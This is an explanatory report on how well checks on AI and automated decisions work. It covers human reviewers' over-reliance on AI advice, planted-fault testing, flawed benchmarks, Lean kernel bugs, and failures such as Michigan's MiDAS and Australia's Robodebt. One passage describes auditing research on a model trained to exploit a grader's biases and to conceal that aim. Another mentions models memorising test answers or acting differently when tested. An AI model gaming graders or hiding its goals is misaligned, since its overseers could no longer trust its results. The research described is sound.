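In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct assessment because of the AI's wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

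One measure of how far advice pulls a reviewer is the *weight of advice*:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the reviewer's initial estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the final one. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%. The weight is 0.5, so half of the AI's error has survived the review. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own, and more influence under time pressure than without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

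Heavy workloads can also reduce the effort that goes into each case. In the delegation model described earlier, Huang and colleagues often write the chance of detecting an error as 1 − *e*^(−*αs*), where *s* is the effort spent checking and *α* the reviewer's skill. If ten minutes on a case catches 90% of errors, the formula implies that five minutes will catch about 68% and two minutes only 37%. Halving the time would more than triple the share of errors missed. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why an agency should test reviewers at their normal working pace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for reviewers, then pausing low-priority AI agents or adding staff when the work exceeds it.

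### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to produce a result, and a convincing result can hide a mistake in any of them. In *Looks Fine to Me (2026)*, 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no obvious sign. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

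Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily make their reviews more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)* tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that judged such a display by its reviewers' confidence would overestimate how much it improved accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs and need to supervise the work while it is under way.

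People can still contribute something that AI agents lack. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation (2026)*, a human worked with several AI agents on three real experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents often corrected errors before anyone else did, so the human did not necessarily miss the rest. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no scientific sense.

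Some evidence also suggests that experts do better in their own jobs than in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found nine studies that reported over-reliance on automated advice and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks suited to their field, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. The medical experiments did use experts, but with simulated advice or invented cases. In two of them, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that tested it, an error rate few clinics would accept. The experiments give good reason to doubt an untested reviewer, but they cannot establish the detection rate in a particular office.

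### Testing checkers with planted faults

In Gujarat, repeat measurements exposed false reports because real pollution varied and someone else could measure it. Where nobody can easily repeat the check, testers can plant faults instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known-bad outputs in among those that people review for approval. Testers can invent the cases or use past ones, establishing the right answers through a slower review.

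Forensic laboratories have long used a version of this test. In ordinary proficiency testing, analysts know which samples are tests and may take extra care with them, so in blind testing, quality staff disguise the samples as evidence from real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) describes such a programme in Houston. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 blind samples and recognised only 51 as tests, or about 6%. A benefits agency could similarly put invented claims with faulty draft rulings into a referee's queue, as long as it removed them before they led to payments.

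Researchers have tested people who audit AI models by planting a fault in a model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from an automatic grader by exploiting the grader's known biases, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The model also learned to conceal this aim. Four teams who had not been told the aim then had three days to find it, and three did. Those three could examine the model's internal parameters and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Greater access probably helped, but the evidence is weak because only one team lacked it.

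Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single investigation by an agent found the same hidden aim 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from written documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from examples of it.

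### What a detection rate can establish

If an auditor finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. An auditor with a true rate of 68% would still find 18 or more about one time in forty, and one with a true rate of 99% would find 18 or fewer about as rarely. In the auditing game, three of four teams succeeded, which would give an interval from about 19% to 99% even if the teams had worked under identical conditions.

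This uncertainty can determine whether an AI keeps its authority. For example, the auditor might report an error rate of 2.5% in a benefits system whose limit is 3%. Dividing by a detection rate of 90% gives a corrected error rate of 2.8%, which is acceptable, but a detection rate of 68% would put it at about 3.7%. If the auditor had instead found 180 of 200 planted faults, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 85% and 94%, and the corrected error rate would stay below 3% throughout. This calculation treats the reported 2.5% as exact, and a small sample of decisions would add further uncertainty.

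Planting more faults does not make a test more accurate if they are easier to find than real ones, as in the earlier example of testers who planted only arithmetic errors. Simple faults are the easiest to invent. At the detection rates Beck and colleagues measured, reviewers would catch 82% of the faults in a test made up entirely of miscopied figures. They would catch only about 41% of real errors if four-fifths of those were misapplied rules and the rest were miscopied figures.

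Earlier checks can leave reviewers with errors that are harder to catch on average. Suppose an AI makes 50 easy errors, of which a reviewer would catch 95%, and 50 hard ones, of which the reviewer would catch 40%, for an average of about 68%. If software removes 45 of the easy errors first, the reviewer sees 5 easy and 50 hard ones and catches 45% of them. A test that plants easy and hard errors in the original proportions would therefore overstate the share of real errors the reviewer catches.

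People also search harder when they expect to find something. The teams in the auditing game were asked to investigate a suspicious model, but a referee approving routine rulings all day has no such warning. Testers need to include some sound models in these games to measure how often auditors wrongly flag them as faulty.

A tester can make a planted fault subtle, as Marks and colleagues did, so planted faults are not always easier to detect than real ones. The best safeguard is to copy mistakes that have occurred in real use and report a separate detection rate for each type. The copied mistakes will still not include any type that nobody has noticed yet.

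## Errors found in tests, answer keys and proof checkers

Planted faults test a check only against errors that someone has thought of. Records of mistakes found in well-known checks include some that nobody expected. Mathematics and software are good places to look for these records because people often call both fields verifiable and anyone can rerun many of the checks.

### A quick check and a long one

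The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian of a map is a determinant calculated from the map's rates of change. If the Jacobian is non-zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture held that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial inverse works everywhere.

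Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July 2026 and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

Two calculations are enough to verify it. The first shows that the Jacobian is −2 for all values of x, y and z. The second, which can be done by hand with basic fraction arithmetic, shows that the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). No inverse can exist, because it would have to send one output to two different inputs.

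Finding the map was far harder. More than 1,300 coefficients in the Jacobian had to be zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. His post puts the number of coefficients that had to be zero at 1,299, but his formula gives 1,329. The error is harmless because neither of the two calculations uses that number.

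One bad step among thousands can ruin a long proof, so checking by machine is very valuable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Cook points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the company posted a formal proof in Lean alongside the readable one. If Lean's kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms. Mathematicians then don't need to read every step, but they do need to check that the formal definitions of a fluid flow and its breakdown match those in the original question.

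The Jacobian counterexample was also checked by machine. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it in the proof assistant Isabelle and reports that versions in Lean, another proof assistant, appeared on the day of the announcement.

### Faults in a proof checker

Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference. This bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect *comparator*, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

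The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a complicated kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) say that false proofs using this bug could get past even comparator.

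An independently written checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The false disproof therefore passed two checkers, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes. Someone who knows both bugs can write a false proof that passes both checkers every time, so multiplying the two failure rates as if the mistakes were unrelated would badly understate the risk.

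Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short proof of a plain contradiction on 28 July and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Errors outside the kernel can matter too. The security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to display a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The firm's account, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), traces the problem to a function that cuts up strings of text. The fault was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The firm found it while trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6.

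Both false proofs concerned famous problems, so people had good reason to examine them closely. A false step in a proof about obscure benefits software would attract less attention. Even so, proof checkers compare well with the other checks described below, because their known faults are few, specific and quickly repaired. An agency that relied on one would need to install updates promptly and recheck old proofs after each kernel fix.

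### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker's kernel does not detect when someone has proved the wrong theorem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes prove an easier statement in place of the original without showing that the two are equivalent.

A similar problem can arise when the theorem is right but covers too little. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) examines lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents built and proved correct in Lean. Its author found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which no written requirement ruled out. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs as they run. The proofs were sound, but a user who heard only that the library was "proved correct" would have expected them to cover more.

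Sometimes readers need to run the checker themselves. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (Sweeney, 2025), Lean users discussed a claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture in 140 lines of Lean. One user doubted that a proof could be so short and tried the code in Lean's online playground, but the server did not start, possibly because of unusual line endings in the file.

### Answer keys with mistakes in them

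Most tests of AI compare its answers with a key written by people. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess, so that they could mark the AI's work without relying on an AI judge.

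The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 of the 50 correctly. It seemed to do worse at first because several of its answers disagreed with the key. The researchers and specialists rechecked these and found subtle errors in the human solutions. Astra's answer matched the specialists' corrected solution in every such case. A separate automated analysis found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues changed the key to accept more than one answer.

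These corrections came from cases where Astra's answer differed from the key. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, the answer would have matched the key and nobody would have had a reason to check it again.

This problem has been more widespread in physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-marked the results of six leading benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Of the apparent model errors they audited, 63% were due to faults in the benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the main problem was the automatic grader. The study concludes that such tests substantially understate what the best models can do on well-defined problems.

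Even carefully prepared tests can contain mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Many of the problems take a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days. According to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in January 2026 Epoch AI identified issues with two problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, and its grading program had caused one of those issues. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and that a full human review would follow.

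The revised version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these figures:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If correct answers to all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62%.

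A faulty answer key can also favour the wrong system. Suppose a benefits agency uses past rulings as its key, and adjudicators have often overlooked wages reported late. Software that repeats this mistake will score higher than software that applies the law correctly. The agency would then give authority to the worse system, and its test results would seem to justify the choice.

### Software tests

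SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of whether AI can repair software. Each problem comes from a fault that users reported in an open-source project. The model sees the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests the model has not seen. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, kept 500, and published the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

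- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 26, the tests were too wide and covered things the description had not asked for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three while the description mentioned only one.
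- The other 7 had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applies it to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If none of them could be passed fairly, the highest score possible without cheating would be 83.6%, even if all the other problems were sound. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

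Some models nevertheless solved problems whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce some of the problems or fixes from memory. Their scores therefore partly measured what they had seen in training.

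In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which shows some signs of memorisation, but fewer. The Decoder notes a possible commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. The published examples are still good evidence of the flaws, because outsiders can compare the descriptions with the tests.

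The audit provides much less evidence about tests that accept wrong fixes, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, where unfair rejections were most likely. To estimate how often tests accept wrong fixes, reviewers would have to examine fixes that passed. The project's maintainers, who decide which code to accept, would be good reviewers because they also consider whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the project, which passing the tests does not show.

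### Single answers and consistent ones

A sound test can still mislead if models get only one attempt at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and variants.

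These rates are probably worse than in ordinary use, because the researchers built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more time to reason helped models much less with it than with text.

Three different figures could inform a decision to grant authority:

- *Success at least once in several attempts* is useful when a reliable verifier can pick out the right attempt. A model that fails 99 times and then finds a proof that Lean accepts has still proved the theorem. The best five models all scored 100% on this measure in Kelly and colleagues' test, but that would not help a claimant who gets one decision and has no such verifier.
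- *Single-try accuracy* on a representative sample gives the share of wrong decisions to expect if the system decides each claim once.
- *Consistent accuracy* shows whether success on one case carries over to similar cases, and whether the system can repeat it.

A system given authority to make a set of decisions will mostly face cases that nobody has tested. Its consistent accuracy should therefore determine whether it receives that authority, while its single-try accuracy is the right figure for estimating the harm once it has it. If software correctly handles a claim from a worker with two employers but fails when the employers appear in the opposite order, the first result is poor evidence that the software can be trusted with such claims.

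Repeated runs can also show whether a majority vote would help. If software is wrong 3% of the time, a vote among three runs cuts the error rate to about 0.3% if the errors are random, but doesn't reduce it if the software always fails on the same claims.

None of these figures is reliable if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in real use.

### Who found the faults

Outside researchers found the Lean bugs, often with help from AI models, which was possible because the code is public and anyone can run it. The organisations behind FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified found most of the faults in those benchmarks through their own reviews. In *TheoPhysEval*, the specialists rechecked their work when a model's answer differed from the answer key. Rival companies played a smaller part, although OpenAI tested its competitors' models for memorised answers.

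OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Most of the problems remain private to prevent models from learning the answers, but this also keeps out people who might notice a mistake in the answer key. A benchmark's owner could give a few independent experts access under an agreement not to publish the questions.

The searches for errors in physics and software tests mostly began with answers that had been marked wrong, so they were good at finding unfair rejections. False acceptances matter more when deciding whether to give an AI authority, and finding them requires someone to re-examine a random sample of answers that passed. Few developers have a commercial reason to pay for this, since it can only lower their scores.

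The time taken to correct a fault also varied widely. Lean's developers fixed the kernel in an hour once they had a short proof of a contradiction, because nobody could dispute that the kernel was wrong. SWE-bench Verified was widely used for 18 months before OpenAI withdrew its support, and at least six engineers had to judge each problem to establish that a test was unfair.

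## Automated decisions in public services and medicine

Faulty systems in public services and medicine can do more harm than a benchmark mistake that distorts a score. People can lose money or miss treatment before anyone discovers the fault. The organisation running the system may also profit from its errors, as happened in Michigan.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a $47 million computer system called MiDAS in 2013. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

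MiDAS searched six years of records for discrepancies. When it found one, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in, and the agency did not write, email or phone to alert them. If a claimant failed to reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud, ended any benefits and demanded repayment with penalties of up to 400%, all without human involvement. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes a woman who had been eligible for benefits after losing her job at a cleaning company, but received a letter saying she owed more than $13,000.

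Many of the discrepancies were not real. The agency had transferred some old records incorrectly, and MiDAS did not take in recent paper documents. It also spread each claimant's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, so people who had honestly reported a week without work appeared to have hidden income.

The main check was an appeal to an administrative law judge within 30 days. According to Gilman, most people learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline, and the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. Those who did appeal usually won. A state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

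By 2014 the agency had ample warning from the appeals, but nothing obliged it to act. One judge called its evidence "laughable". Gilman cites newspaper reports that agency managers complained about critical judges to a senior official, who then put pressure on those judges. In August 2015 officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). The agency stopped making fully automatic findings at about that time, nearly two years after it began, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press.

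The state had a financial reason to be slow. Its annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, an agency fund made up mostly of fraud fines had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget.

The best-known error rate comes from a state review of more than 22,000 findings, which concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Gilman says the agency carried out this review, while a federal appeals court credited the state's Auditor General. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* gives figures from a fuller review, which found that MiDAS was wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases it decided alone, and that 44% of the findings were wrong in another 22,589 cases where people played some part. That makes about 44,000 false findings, more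 than twice the 20,000 in early accounts. The lower rate in the second group may reflect the staff's work or a different mix of cases, but it is still far too high for a process that involved people.

Missing records made the faults harder to investigate. Escher, Banovic and Green (2026) report that missing data from the contractor obstructed the state auditor. The Detroit Free Press had to use Michigan's freedom of information law to get records of the data-import fault, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

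Weekly payroll records could have shown whether a claimant had worked, but not whether they meant to deceive. Under the verification proposal, MiDAS would therefore have been allowed to flag a mismatch for an investigator, but not to decide that the claimant had committed fraud.

Michigan was later too lenient. During the pandemic the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to process claims faster, according to Bridge Michigan. An audit found that the state might still collect another $840 million in fraud penalties, some of which it had set too low (WKAR, 2023). Counting only false accusations would not have revealed these losses.

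### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015, its government used annual tax records to look for benefit overpayments. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims the full $600 for the other 13 fortnights. The worker owes nothing, but the software averages the $26,000 of wages over the whole year. That gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment by $450, so the software calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850.

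A second program could verify this arithmetic by repeating it and getting the same result every time, but the method would still fail validation because average income does not show what someone earned while claiming. Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady, and many people on unemployment benefit have irregular work.

The government largely left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Lawyers were a second check, and they identified the central fault before the scheme began. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), government lawyers advised in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging did not comply with social security law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not reveal that the scheme needed new legislation.

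Officials had several later chances to stop. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful. An appeal could have led to a public judgment from a higher court, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method for other people. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, but the department never had the advice finalised. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose job was to investigate complaints about the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court, almost five years after the first legal warning.

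*A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the value of the resulting class-action settlement at about A$1.2 billion, with 470,000 debts refunded or cancelled. Checking would have cost far less. Staff could have taken a random sample of the calculated debts, obtained fortnightly payslips from employers and counted how many debts were real.

Dutch officials also misled parliament about how a faulty algorithm worked. Gilman describes how the tax authorities used it to look for fraud in childcare benefits and accused as many as 30,000 parents. People of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to come under suspicion. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. An overseer who depends on the agency for information needs the power to obtain the underlying records independently.

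### Getting access to the evidence

Claimants' lawyers, judges, journalists and researchers exposed much of what went wrong in these schemes, and many had to fight for records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a catch-22 in court. People challenging a system must explain why they need access to it, but the facts that would justify their request are often inside the system.

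One example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where access was contested. In one case, the court relied on published validation studies. In another, the judges granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies and had a financial interest in the result. They did so partly because of a different DNA program, FST. Someone had examined FST's code and found that it left out certain weak data, a step missing from the published method. Later work showed that leaving out these data overstated the likelihood of guilt.

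*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which compares legal challenges to algorithms, records full access to evidence and a successful outcome in the Michigan class action, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, but no access and a failed challenge over Indiana's automated welfare system. Access to evidence probably helps, but it isn't always necessary, since Californians got mass lockouts from unemployment accounts reversed without it. Public anger may also produce both disclosure and a remedy.

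Documents can be too vague to help people check an automated system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, software that a municipality uses to automate legal rules. The official impact assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but does not explain what they involve. An ombudsman handling a complaint could therefore confirm that tests took place without learning whether they covered the disputed rule. The study found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights.

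An agency that is willing to be audited may still not have recorded what an auditor needs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of a public employment agency with about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies. The records did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24% of them lacked the candidate's gender. Without data on qualifications, auditors cannot tell whether a difference in success rates between two groups came from bias in the system or from differences between the candidates. An agency should therefore decide which records an audit will require before it gives software any authority over decisions.

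### A warning system for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, developed a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff. Clinicians still decide on treatment, and they are also responsible for checking the model. They can easily overrule a false alarm, but may never notice when the model fails to alert them.

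Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

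At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It identified 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly, about one for every 38 stays it flagged. The patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, and the results appeared well over a year after the last of them left.

Sepsis predictions can be checked, because a hospital usually knows within days whether a patient developed the condition, but it is hard to decide which predictions to count. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that a model had an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors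 had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Part of its apparent skill thus came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and alerts based on those signs give doctors little new information.

These results apply to an old version of the model. In 2022 Epic released a revised model that defines the start of sepsis differently, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. Each hospital may be running a different model, so neither Epic's original figures nor the Michigan results can show how well another hospital's version works.

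A weak predictor can also be useful in the right setting. In a randomised trial in one emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the older model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists. Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial tested the model, staff and procedure together, and a hospital needs to know how that combination performs.

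### Medical devices after approval

Monitoring after release is a weak point across medical AI. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of documents for 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. The documents for only 62 devices (9.0%) contained a prospective post-market study, which follows a device's performance in use according to a plan made in advance. Hospitals may have monitored some of the other 630 devices without the FDA documents mentioning it, but a hospital buying one of them could not find such a study there.

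*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined recalls of 950 AI devices after authorisation. Sixty of the devices had accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices that had not been tested on patients. A recall can mean a software correction, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a device hurt someone. But the count leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, which may be why a device without monitoring has no recalls.

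Some medical tools get less scrutiny than diagnostic devices. *Ontario civil servants routinely use unapproved AI* (Reevely, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Ontario's auditor general found faults in AI tools for medical records that the province had already bought.

### Authority granted in stages

Utah is trying a more gradual approach. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens as the number of patients grows.

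The last column of the table adds, for each stage, the highest error rate that would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the physician finding no errors.

| Patients | What the physician does | Does the AI have decision authority? | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | No | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Yes | About 0.75%, if the physician reviews all 400 |
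| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Yes | About 14% from one week's results, if the sample is 20 |

These figures come from the rule of three and its exact form. They show that the first two stages are good at exposing common faults. 85% of the findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong. Even a reviewer who noticed only half of those errors would have had a more than 99% chance of catching at least one while reviewing ten typical cases. If Michigan had required an investigator to approve the first 100 findings, it would very probably have discovered the problem within days.

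Reviewing the first 500 patients is unlikely to reveal rare harms. If one patient in 5,000 has a serious reaction that the AI should have foreseen, the chance that at least one of the first 500 will have it is less than 10%. Restricting the AI to skin treatments is therefore at least as important as the number of reviews, because it limits how much harm an undetected mistake can do.

The weekly samples, by contrast, are meant to detect when a system that used to work gets worse. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2%. A sample of 20 would contain at least one error in about a third of weeks, and four such samples would contain one about 80% of the time, but the AI would continue to prescribe during those weeks. It would be safer to return to the first stage after a major update. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* supports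 this in principle, recommending a new assessment whenever a deployed model changes.

All of this depends on the physicians, whose opinions serve as the ground truth. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it, as the experiments on human reviewers showed. To measure this effect, a second physician could assess some patients without seeing the AI's choice. Patients' results also matter, but acne treatments often take weeks to work. A popular service could serve more than 500 patients before anyone knew whether the first 100 had improved.

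The number of patients treated is also a poor reason for loosening supervision. A company benefits from reaching the next stage quickly, so the state should set a maximum number of errors for each stage and have someone independent of the company decide whether the AI has stayed within it. The rules should also include conditions for moving the AI back a stage, because otherwise its authority could only grow.

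### What developers disclose about AI agents

An AI agent that edits files, makes bookings or changes customer records can act many times before a person looks at the results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about such systems to see which safeguards an outsider could identify. The documents included 46 research papers, along with technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

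A validator counted as independent if it was separate from the component that acted, or if it used meaningfully different evidence. Asking the same model again did not automatically qualify. Only four documents clearly described an independent validator. Another 36 gave partial information, 20 were unclear, two showed that independence was absent, and the question did not apply to one.

Forty documents clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. But only six clearly placed a check before a consequential action, two explained how to undo or repair the effects, and one gave people a way to challenge what had happened. Developers can use a detailed log to find a bug, but the log does not help a traveller whose non-refundable ticket an agent has already cancelled, and who may not know an agent was involved.

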